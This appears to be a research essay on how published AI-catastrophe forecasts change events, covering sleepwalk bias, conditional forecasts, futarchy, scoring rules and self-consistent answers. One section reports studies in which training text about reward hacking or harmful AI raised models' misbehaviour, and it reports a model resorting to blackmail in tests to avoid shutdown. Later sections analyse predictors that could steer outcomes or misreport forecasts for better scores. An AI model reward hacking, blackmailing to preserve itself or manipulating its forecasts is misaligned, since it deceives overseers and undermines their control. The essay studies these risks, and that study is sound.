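Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, reviews how philosophers of science have defined these forecasts. In a standard example, which Roger Buck discussed in 1963, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat, farmers plant less, and the glut never comes. Buck's definition covers a prediction only if it would have turned out differently had it stayed private, and if people believed it and acted on it. Later philosophers required only that the way a prediction was published affected whether it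 came true. Harel thinks this is too broad. For example, a paper that predicts how many papers certain journals will publish could make its own prediction correct by adding one to the total, even if nobody reacted to it.

Harel's own test compares a theory's predictions over time. A theory is self-defeating if its predictions were right at first, then people came to believe them, and their actions were enough to make a later prediction wrong. This avoids asking what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. In one of Harel's examples, scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon, governments and conservation groups responded, and by 2017 it was no longer officially endangered.

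The Ebola model passes the first part of this test, since its estimates for early September were within 9% of the reported counts. But nobody has shown that the reaction to the projection was enough to cause the later gap. A forecast of an AI catastrophe is even harder to test, because there is no series of earlier catastrophes to check the predictor against. A removed answer estimates what would have happened without the warning, so we can't avoid that question.

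Harel's test also treats predictions as true or false, but a 20% forecast isn't false if no catastrophe happens. Matthew Kopec's weaker definition, which Harel mentions, fits better because it requires only that publishing the prediction changes the probability of the event.

Harel divides self-defeating reactions into three kinds. A weak reaction is predictable, like the farmers planting less. A strong one is unpredictable, as when an engineer who hears that an asteroid will hit Earth invents a new way to deflect it. A vicious one comes from people who want to prove the forecaster wrong. Harel concludes that a correct public prediction is impossible when the reaction is strong or vicious.

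For strong reactions, this goes too far if the prediction is a probability. A forecaster only needs to know how likely someone is to invent something that works, not what the engineer will invent. With a new kind of danger, though, that likelihood is mostly a guess, so anyone who adjusts a removed answer for inventions that a warning might prompt should give a wide range.

A forecast can also change how people record events without changing the events themselves. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives the example of police who send more patrols to an area where a computer predicts crime, and then record more crime because more officers are there to see it. Similarly, a warning about "serious AI incidents" could lead regulators to log incidents they would once have ignored. A question about catastrophe should therefore use a threshold that is hard to reinterpret,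 such as a number of deaths.

### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argues that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. His examples include forecasts of resource shortages and of computer failures in the year 2000. He calls this sleepwalk bias because the forecasters imagine people sleepwalking into disaster. He suggests that it occurs because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it, and because forecasters often confuse what they expect to happen with what would happen if nobody acted.

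Commenters on the post replied with disasters that people did sleepwalk into, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert claims only that forecasters expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. As one commenter pointed out, testing that claim would require a representative sample of past warnings, which a list of memorable cases doesn't provide.

Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

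- The disaster comes too fast for people to react.
- People can't easily see it coming.
- More immediate concerns push it aside.
- Conflict, or the hope that others will pay, stops people from cooperating.
- The problem is technically harder than they first thought.

All of these could apply to AI. He named AGI as a possible case of the second, and competition between developers makes the fourth likely. The bias is therefore a reason to check what response a forecast assumes, but it doesn't justify cutting every AI risk estimate by a fixed amount.

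One reply is that experts on AI risk already allow for society's response. Schubert accepts that people who study existential risk may have overcome the bias, or even overcorrected for it. But *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that experts disagree so widely about AI risk partly because they assume different responses without saying so. If so, the reply holds for only some experts.

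We can check how much further government action an expert's forecast assumes by comparing it with her forecasts for different government responses. Suppose she puts the overall risk at 10%, but at 16% if governments did nothing more and 4% if they acted strongly. If those are the only two possibilities, her overall figure implies a 50% chance of strong action. If her overall figure were also 16%, she would be assuming that governments do nothing more.

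Even an expert who passes this check has probably not allowed for the response to her own forecast. That omission hardly matters for one expert among many, but it could matter a great deal for a predictor that governments trust. A predictor may also have picked up sleepwalk bias from training text in which people presented warnings as predictions. Its operator should therefore ask what response its forecast assumes. If the forecast already includes the response to everyone else's warnings, lowering it for sleepwalk bias would count that response twice.

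### When later AI systems learn from the warning

A forecast about AI, unlike one about Ebola, can become training data for the systems it describes. Developers train language models on text from the internet, including stories and predictions about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. If models learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, a published warning could increase the danger it describes.

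In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a narrow version of this at Anthropic. They trained models on invented documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, and another model's rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. Documents that described Claude as never reward hacking lowered the rates to 3.5% and 2.9%.

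Realistic further training removed the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that grade the model's code, though some small effects remained. In a separate experiment, further training seemed to suppress the effect, but it returned when the researchers rewarded the models for hacking. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say they used an unusually large amount of text.

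In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's documents AI systems made harmful choices, and in the other's they made good ones. The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with a good option and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. They based some of the scenarios on *AI 2027*.

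The models chose the harmful option this often:

| Training text | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of harmful AI had a small effect, which didn't carry over to the other scenarios. Adding good examples had a much larger effect. All four models then received the same further training, which included safety examples. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the harmful option only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with harmful examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that warnings make AI worse.

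The scenarios are also much simpler than real work, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training and see how much the results vary by chance. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested some of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. The differences mostly faded after the model learned to reason through maths and coding problems, even without safety training. In more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, the good and harmful documents gave similar results on average.

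Anthropic still thinks the effect has occurred in one of its own models, Claude Opus 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company attributed this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. It added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

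In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, defends publishing such scenarios. It argues that later training shapes a model's behaviour more than web text does, that one more story among thousands hardly matters, and that developers can filter their data if the effect turns out to be serious. OpenAI's results support the first argument more than those of Tice and colleagues do. The second argument is convincing for a single scenario, but less so for a predictor that publishes thousands of detailed ones.

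None of these experiments tested a bare probability. A forecast of 20% gives a model hardly anything to imitate, while an explanation of how an AI might deceive its developers gives it more. So an operator can publish the number and the main reasons without much worry, and ask developers to leave detailed scenarios out of their training data. The operator should also specify whether "nobody reads this answer" covers future AI systems that train on it. It should cover them if the forecast runs to 2035, because developers will train many new models before then.

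### How to report the number

Besides following the rules for wording any removal, an operator who publishes a removed catastrophe forecast should:

1. Say who is assumed not to hear the forecast, including whether future AI systems train on it.
2. Name the response that the forecast does assume, such as governments reacting to other warnings as they normally would.
3. Estimate how far publication could move the risk in each direction, or admit that nobody has estimated it.
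4. Put the condition in the same sentence as the number, and in the headline.
5. Never call the number "the risk of an AI catastrophe".

Such a forecast might read: "If nobody outside our team hears this forecast and no AI system trains on it, the chance that AI kills at least a million people by the end of 2035 is 20%. We assume that our system stays in use and that governments respond to other warnings as we expect. Publishing the forecast could plausibly lower the chance to 12% or raise it to 22%."

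Officials may still want a single figure. KSL's profile of Meltzer includes a story he tells about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly told an economist that "ranges are for cattle" and demanded a number. An operator under that pressure should give a rough estimate of the actual-world answer and say how uncertain it is, rather than give the removed answer, which is easier to defend but answers a different question.

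## Ask for forecasts conditional on a policy

An official deciding whether to back an AI law needs to know the chance of a catastrophe if the law passes and the chance if it doesn't. A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if someone takes a stated action. It is the first alternative to a removed answer, and it suits anyone who can influence the action.

Conditional forecasts avoid much of the error of self-removal because the question specifies how people respond. In the earlier example of a published warning, the answer with the predictor's influence removed was 20%, but the actual risk was 16.4% because the warning might lead governments to adopt rules that cut the risk to 8%. The predictor could instead announce a risk of 20% without the rules and 8% with them. Both figures stay correct whatever governments do, provided the announcement affects the risk only through the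 rules.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives another reason to prefer a pair of conditional forecasts to a single forecast. Climate scientists worry that if their forecasts account for society's response, they will sound mild enough to weaken that response. With two forecasts, they can report both the alarming risk if society does nothing and the lower risk if it acts.

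### From one question to four

"Will there be an AI catastrophe?" doesn't specify the policy, whether the predictor is in use, or who reads its answers. Suppose a government is considering a law that would pause the training of more capable AI systems for two years from January 2028. It defines a catastrophe as AI killing at least a million people by the end of 2035. It could ask for the probability of that in four cases:

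1. The law takes effect, the predictor stays in use, and the public reads this forecast.
2. The law doesn't take effect, the predictor stays in use, and the public reads this forecast.
3. The law takes effect, the predictor stays in use, and only the government reads this forecast.
4. The law doesn't take effect, the predictor stays in use, and only the government reads this forecast.

The difference between the first two answers is the law's effect if the forecast is public, and the difference between the last two is its effect if the forecast stays private. Comparing the first answer with the third shows the effect of publication when the law is in place. If the government might also switch the predictor off, it needs to ask two more questions about that case, one with the law and one without. Each extra yes-or-no condition can double the number of questions, so it's best to include only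 conditions that could change the decision.

The questions should also specify how the law passes or fails. Otherwise, a predictor can give a correct answer that makes a good law look harmful.

### A good law that looks harmful

Suppose that before the vote, AI either looks visibly dangerous, perhaps because of a serious accident, or it doesn't. These invented numbers describe the two cases:

| | Chance of this case | Chance the law passes | Catastrophe with the law | Catastrophe without it |
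|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is visible | 30% | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| Danger isn't visible | 70% | 10% | 2% | 4% |

The law halves the risk in both cases. But suppose we ask a predictor for the chance of catastrophe given that the law passes, and it treats this as conditioning. It first works out what the law's passage reveals about the danger. Visible danger and a law together have probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. A law without visible danger has probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. So if the law passes, the chance that danger is visible is 0.24 / 0.31 = 0.774, and the chance of catastrophe is

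0.774 × 15% + 0.226 × 2% = 12.1%.

If the law fails, the same reasoning suggests that the world is probably safe. Visible danger without a law has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and neither danger nor a law has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The chance that danger is visible is then 0.06 / 0.69 = 0.087, and the chance of catastrophe is

0.087 × 30% + 0.913 × 4% = 6.3%.

The forecast risk is twice as high with the law because legislatures mostly pass it in worlds that are already dangerous, much as people in hospital are sicker than people at home. A legislator who saw only these two answers would wrongly conclude that the law doubles the risk.

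Now treat the law as an intervention. Setting it from outside tells us nothing about the danger, so the 30% stays where it is:

with the law, 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 2% = 5.9%

without the law, 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 4% = 11.8%.

All four figures are correct. A foreign insurer who knows nothing about the danger and hears that the law has passed should put the risk at 12.1%. Before the news, the insurer should have put it at 8.1%, so the news raises the estimate even though the law itself lowers the risk. Someone deciding whether to pass the law should compare 5.9% with 11.8%.

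Legislators who already know whether danger is visible can get an even better forecast by including that fact in the question. They would then compare 15% with 30%, or 2% with 4%. Within each row of the table, conditioning and intervening give the same forecast, because nothing else in the example links the law to the danger. Real laws have many such links, including secret briefings and the competence of the government, and nobody can list them all, so the predictor still needs a causal model.

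A simple way to test for this mistake, similar to the test for a removed predictor, is to ask how likely it is that danger was visible before the vote, first supposing that the law passes and then that it fails. A predictor that treats the law as an intervention will answer 30% both times, whereas answers of 77% and 9% show that a predictor is conditioning on the vote's outcome.

### Betting markets have the same problem

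In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. A conditional market works the same way, except that it cancels and refunds every trade if a stated condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to choose policies, an idea he calls futarchy.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects that these markets estimate what will happen if a decision is made, not what the decision would cause. One example is a market on nuclear war in which bets count only if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the risk of American and Russian forces fighting, but also that a president who gives such an order is in a combative mood and might do other dangerous things. The price would then overstate the danger of the no-fly zone itself.

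The problem remains even if the market makes the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. There is a market for each coin, and the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price. If traders will learn which way B lands before the markets close, a contract on B is nearly risk-free. Either B always lands heads and the contract pays, or B's price collapses, the organiser doesn't flip it, and the buyer gets a refund. So people pay more for B, although A is more likely to land heads. When someone ran this as a real market, traders bid B far above A until they learned which way B lands.

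Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't fix this as long as low prices cancel the bets. Two traders may agree about everything that happens if the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would happen otherwise. They should pay the same price under any payout rule, so the price can't reveal both of their beliefs.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the bias exists but argues that it arises only when new information comes out after traders set prices and before the decision is made. He suggests announcing the timing of a decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. If a decision could come at any time, he suggests including the option of waiting in each round.

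This works well for the pause law if we ask on the day of the vote. By then everyone knows whether danger is visible, so the forecasts are 15% and 30% if it is, or 2% and 4% if it isn't. It works less well if legislators have seen confidential results from AI laboratories that the forecaster hasn't. It doesn't help at all with a question asked today about a law in 2030, since years of news will arrive before the vote.

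### Only one branch gets a score

If a predictor gives 5.9% with the law and 11.8% without it, we can check at most one of these figures, because the law either passes or it doesn't. This makes the predictor's skill hard to measure and can reward the predictor for lying about an option to get people to reject it.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. One action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The decision-maker takes whichever looks better, and the expert's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the expert is honest, the decision-maker picks the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If the expert claims the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises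 to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

The same incentive could distort advice about the pause law. Under the squared penalty from the bank-run example, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.056 with the law and 0.104 without it, so the predictor would favour the law, but only by luck. It would favour a policy that made catastrophe 95% likely over both options, because the expected penalty would be only 0.048.

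In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues showed how to restore honesty by sometimes choosing at random. The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides the score for the chosen action by the probability it had. If an action had a 5% chance, its forecast counts 20 times as much when it is chosen. On average, every forecast then counts equally, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues also proved that strict honesty in such a market requires every action to have some chance.

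As the chance approaches zero, the multiplier and the decision-maker's possible loss grow without limit. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that small chances make rewards highly variable, and that the decision-maker must sometimes take an action the forecasts rate as worse.

This last drawback is severe for AI policy. Suppose a government follows the forecasts 99% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. If the pause law cuts the risk from 11.8% to 5.9%, the 1% chance of rejecting it adds 0.059 percentage points to the risk. If the disaster would kill a million people, randomizing adds about 590 expected deaths. The government would also need about 100 such decisions, on average, to get one random result, and it may face only one of them. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random. The predictor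 again has an incentive to lie if it expects the government to ignore an unwelcome draw.

Random choice is more realistic for small decisions. A regulator could randomly choose which of several similar developers to inspect first, then score the predictor's forecasts of how inspections affect reported incidents. The scores would reveal little about how accurate its forecasts about pauses or catastrophes are.

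### Paying for good advice, or making predictors compete

Another approach is to ask for a recommendation. Chen, Kash and Ruberry showed that, for a broad class of preferences, a decision-maker can get a single expert to reveal the best action. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* identifies which payments make an expert recommend honestly and forecast the result.

Rewarding an expert for accurate forecasts doesn't work, because the expert can score higher by recommending a worse action with a more predictable outcome. Suppose the best action leads to ten equally likely outcomes and a bad one leads to a single certain outcome. Under a standard quadratic rule, an expert who forecasts honestly scores 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that payments can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and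 how much value to expect from it. All the payment rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's project. If shares are offered at a range of prices, the expert buys until the price exceeds what a share is worth, which reveals the expected value.

To use this for the pause law, a government would have to assign each outcome a value. It could count no catastrophe as 1 and a catastrophe as 0. The expected value with the law would then be 0.941, which implies the 5.9% chance of a catastrophe. But a predictor with shares in that value would gain by recommending any measure that lowers the risk, whatever other harm it did. The predictor would also have a stake in what happens, which LawZero's rule against rewarding a predictor for the consequences of its answers is meant to prevent.

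Hudson instead proposes that two or more predictors compete. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. An outcome that is easy to predict raises everyone's accuracy and gives nobody an advantage. In the example above, suppose one predictor falsely gives the first action a 20% chance while the other honestly gives it 50%. A decision-maker who believes the more favourable forecast for each action still picks the first action, and the dishonest predictor's expected score is −0.22.

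In Hudson's toy simulations, this kind of training also reduced manipulation that predictors had already learned. The main proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, but no AI system knows them for a pause law. Predictors also have only a weak incentive to be honest about the action nobody takes, because their forecasts for it are never scored. A government could therefore get a good forecast for the law it passes and a poor one for the alternative.

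### Honest conditional forecasts still change events

A predictor will affect which policy people choose even if it has no incentive to steer them. If it announces 5.9% with the law and 11.8% without it, more legislators will probably vote for the law. This effect on the vote doesn't make either figure wrong, because each is conditional on a particular outcome of the vote.

The figures from conditioning are less stable because they depend on how legislators decide, which announcing the forecast can change. Suppose the announcement leads legislators to pass the law with probability 0.8 whether or not danger is visible. The law's passage is then no longer evidence of danger, so the chance of catastrophe given the law falls from 12.1% to 5.9%.

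Forecasts can also affect how people carry out a policy. If developers read that the risk without a law is 11.8%, they may take voluntary precautions that lower it to 9%. The law would then reduce the risk by 3.1 points instead of 5.9. A regulator who reads that the risk with the law is 5.9% may decide that the pause is enough and neglect other safeguards, which would raise that risk. Both reactions can happen after the vote, so conditioning the forecast on a policy doesn't rule them out. This is why the four questions specify who reads the forecast.

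To calculate the overall risk from a pair of conditional forecasts, we also need the chance that the law passes, and the announcement affects that chance.

### Conditional forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, regularly surveys AI experts, accurate amateur forecasters known as superforecasters, and the public. In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two rates of AI progress up to 2030:

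| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecasters put the risk by 2050 or 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, but that doesn't show that a law to slow AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Progress could be slow because of technical limits, a war or an earlier law, and each would affect the risk differently. The forecasters did explain part of the gap causally, saying that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity, so their forecasts already account for some regulation.

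The same survey shows how precise a condition has to be. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. If someone had asked for the risk of catastrophe "if a major government restricts an AI model", people would now disagree about whether the condition had been met.

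The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) comes closer to forecasting the effects of policies. It asked 69 economists and several other groups what each of six policies would do if the US adopted it "in isolation". That is much closer to asking about an intervention than asking what the economy will look like if Congress passes the policy. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists expected support for retraining to raise the share of people in the labour force by 1 percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, by 2030. They expected a universal basic income to lower it by 2 points.

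Economists gave retraining a 10% chance of adoption and rapid AI progress a 14% chance. If the two are independent, there's about a 1.4% chance that both will happen and we can compare the forecast with the outcome. Even then, we'd see how many people were in the labour force with the policy, but not how many would have been without it.

Some questions do call for conditioning. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked about a future trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work.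 Forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if the trial found a fivefold improvement. They were right to update on that result because it would be evidence about what people can already do with AI, even though it wouldn't cause outbreaks.

### Branching scenarios

Some organisations write several scenarios that branch at important decisions, instead of giving probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each, so that policymakers can check whether a policy would work in very different futures.

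To build them, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't. One is a binding safety agreement between at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China. The nine factors have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

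Readers therefore can't infer how likely an outcome is from the number of scenarios that contain it. The team describes its scenarios as "not predictive". It left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, and explained that it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because those futures were unlikely.

Stories can also encourage the mistake in the pause-law example. In one ending, hackers use freely downloadable models to attack businesses and governments, and the US, the EU and China then ban the open publication of large models. The ban appears in a bad future because the attacks prompted it. A reader who compared this ending with a calmer one without a ban could easily get the effect of the ban backwards.

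Scenarios are better than conditional forecasts at revealing which conditions to ask about. A forecaster who gives 5.9% for a pause law may not have considered that developers could move abroad, whereas someone writing a scenario has to decide what developers do next. The Forecasting Research Institute has experimented with conditional trees, an intermediate method that arranges forecasting questions in branches.

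Probabilities are better than stories for keeping a set of futures up to date. In the Plateau scenario, AI progress levels off by late 2026. A forecaster who gave that scenario a probability in 2025 could have raised or lowered it as each new model came out. The story alone has no probability to update, so readers have to judge for themselves how likely it is.

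## Find an answer that stays true after it is announced

Conditional forecasts suit people who can influence the policy in question. An insurer or a journalist usually can't, and wants a single probability for what will happen. To provide one, the predictor can keep its own influence in the calculation, rather than removing it, and look for a number that is still right after people have reacted to it.

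Since g(p) is the true probability after the predictor announces p, the announcement is wrong by g(p) − p. It is self-consistent when

g(p) = p.

If we plot g with the announced probability along the bottom and the true probability up the side, the self-consistent answers are the points where the curve meets the diagonal.

### When a self-consistent answer exists

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts how Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a prediction can make it wrong. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, used fixed-point theorems from topology to show that if the outcome depends continuously on the prediction, at least one public prediction will come true, even if people react by moving away from whatever the forecaster says.

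Let g(p) be the true probability of an event after the predictor announces p. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so g(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0% and at most zero when p is 100%. If g is continuous, g(p) − p must therefore equal zero for some p, and the predictor is right if it announces that p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes.

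If the curve is not continuous, it can jump over the diagonal, as it did for the AI bill that no forecast got right. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example in which an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below 50% and impossible if the forecast is 50% or more, so every forecast is wrong.

Jumps are more likely when one person reacts than when many do. Thousands of investors have different thresholds for acting, so their decisions add up to a fairly smooth curve. A regulator who sends inspectors whenever a forecast falls below 80% produces a jump. If the forecaster doesn't know the regulator's exact threshold, their estimate of g is smooth, but the regulator can still see that the published number is wrong.

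When no single number stays true after it is announced, a conditional forecast sometimes does. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables influence which, we can guarantee a correct conditional forecast exactly when the announcement affects the outcome only through the condition. The forecasts for the pause law fail this test if they also prompt voluntary precautions. Then even the conditional forecast has a reaction function, and we have to look for a self-consistent answer.

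### A pause and a warning

Suppose we ask whether a leading AI developer will stop training more capable systems for at least six months, starting within the next year. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the predictor says nothing, the chance is 30%. If it announces p, the chance is

g(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

Raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the true chance by 6, because a developer that expects its rivals to pause loses less by pausing too. Announcing a forecast of 0% lowers the chance to 20%, which is lower than if no forecast were announced, because it suggests that nobody would follow.

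The removed answer is 30%, but announcing it makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 38%. The self-consistent answer solves p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 50%. The removed answer is therefore off by 8 points if the operator publishes it, and by 20 points if the operator publishes the self-consistent answer instead.

Now suppose the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe by a given date. The chance is 20% if the predictor says nothing, and people take precautions in proportion to the warning:

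g(p) = 0.20 − 0.8p.

Announcing a risk of p changes the actual risk to 0.20 − 0.8p for announcements up to 25%, and to zero for anything higher. Without an announcement the risk is 20%, but announcing 20% cuts it to 4%. The announced and actual risks match when p = 0.20 − 0.8p, so the self-consistent answer is about 11%.

Announcing the accurate forecast of 11% leaves the risk at 11%, while announcing 20% lowers it to 4%. But if an operator kept publishing numbers that were too high in order to lower the risk, and readers noticed, they would take the next warning less seriously, and g would change. Publishing two conditional forecasts, one with precautions and one without, avoids this problem.

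### Several answers that would all come true

In the bank-run example, the newspaper will be accurate whether it prints 10%, 60% or 90%, but a run is nine times as likely if it prints 90% as if it prints 10%. A forecaster who chooses among self-consistent answers is therefore also choosing how likely the outcome is, and we can't tell from even a perfect record of accuracy whether the forecaster chose with an outcome in mind.

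An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how much control this can give a predictor. A marker moves one step left or right at each moment, and the predictor announces the chance that it will go right. Any chance it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance. The predictor could therefore keep the marker near a chosen spot, while making only correct forecasts, by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of that spot and 25% whenever it is to the right.

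Their rule against training on consequences is meant to stop a system from learning to do this. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so a predictor that satisfies the rule must treat them alike and can't pull the marker from both sides towards a spot on the right. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still pull the marker towards the exact centre, because mirroring doesn't move the centre.

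We can often tell whether a question could have several self-consistent answers without knowing g exactly. Between any two such answers, the true probability must rise by as much as the forecast does. So there is at most one answer if each extra point in the forecast always adds less than a point to the true probability, as in the pause example, or if the true probability falls as the forecast rises, as when people heed a warning. Several answers are possible for a bank run, or for a pause that each developer would join only if it was confident that the others would.

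### How LawZero would choose

Bengio and colleagues write the requirement for a released answer q as

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)).

Here Q is the Predictor's probability, y is the event and x is the background information. A released answer has to match what the Predictor expects to happen after its release. This condition is g(p) = p, where the Predictor supplies g.

The Predictor has one right target for each hypothetical release, so it has no choice to make. The scaffold, which is the software around the Predictor, chooses what to release. It tries different values of q and looks for one that meets the requirement. If no value does, it can release the one that comes closest.

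If several answers are self-consistent, the scaffold has to choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues list some acceptable ones, including how well the Predictor is calibrated on fixed data, how closely an answer meets the requirement, and which answer has the lower predicted probability of harm. Most of these can't distinguish between self-consistent answers, because all such answers meet the requirement exactly and calibration measures the Predictor rather than the candidate answers. That leaves the predicted probability of harm, so the scaffold would choose 10% for the bank.

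In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest instead choosing without considering the consequences, for instance by taking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the answer closest to 50%, the newspaper would print 60% and give the bank a much worse chance than it could have had.

The harm rule seems to work better for a bank than for AI policy, because nearly everyone agrees that a bank run is bad. Suppose that 10% and 85% would both be self-consistent forecasts of an industry-wide pause. An operator who thinks a pause would prevent disasters would have the scaffold release 85%, while one who thinks it would put a reckless rival ahead would choose 10%. Auditors could confirm that the scaffold had followed its rule, but the operator would still have used the forecast to take a side in a political dispute.

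### Answer with a range instead

Heitzig proposes to avoid the choice by having the predictor announce a set of probabilities that a rule fully determines. He presents this as an alternative to counterfactual questions, which he attributes partly to Fornasiere and colleagues. He describes the simplest version of these questions as deleting the answer. But Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if the system output q, so his objection applies to self-removal and not to their proposal. Their questions would supply the reaction function that his method needs.

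A set should not count as coming true just because it contains the true probability after the predictor announces it. "Between 0% and 100%" always passes that test. For the bank, 10% alone and 90% alone pass too, so the predictor would again have to choose.

Heitzig's stricter condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who hears "10% to 40%" may settle on 15% and act on that, or may ignore the forecast. A set of probabilities is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the true probabilities that could result when readers adopt any part of it or ignore it. Several sets may satisfy this condition, but one is always contained in all the others, and the predictor announces that one.

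The smallest set exists because enlarging a set gives readers more parts to adopt and never removes a possible result. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest solution for any operation with this property. To build it, the predictor starts with the probability that follows from silence and adds the probability that follows from announcing that number. It then repeats this step for every combination of the numbers found so far. In some cases it also has to add the limits that these numbers approach.

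In Heitzig's example, a founder asks a predictor how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. Only the answers 10%, 80% and 90% stay true once announced. If the predictor says nothing, the chance is 40%. Under Heitzig's reaction function, announcing 40% makes the true chance 31%, announcing 31% makes it 23%, and announcing each new chance in turn brings it down towards 10%. The 80% answer is unstable, because repeating this process from slightly below 80% also leads down to 10%, while starting slightly above it leads up to 90%.

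Heitzig adds that a wide range unsettles the founder and moves her chances back towards 40%. The smallest strongly self-consistent set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with separate points scattered up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because they can't be reached by starting from silence.

That set would be awkward to publish, and Heitzig considers two variants. One must include every self-consistent answer, which gives 10% to 90%. The other allows only unbroken ranges, which gives 10% to 40%. He leaves open which principle is better. The designers still have to choose, and the choice matters because "10% to 40%" will discourage investors more than "10% to 90%". But they can choose once, before they know what anyone will ask.

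**The interval theorem.** For unbroken ranges, Heitzig proves a simple result under three conditions:

- The reaction function is continuous.
- It never falls as the announced probability rises.
- Announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single number within it would. He calls this "no overshoot".

The answer then goes from the probability if the predictor says nothing to the self-consistent answer we reach by starting at that probability and applying g repeatedly.

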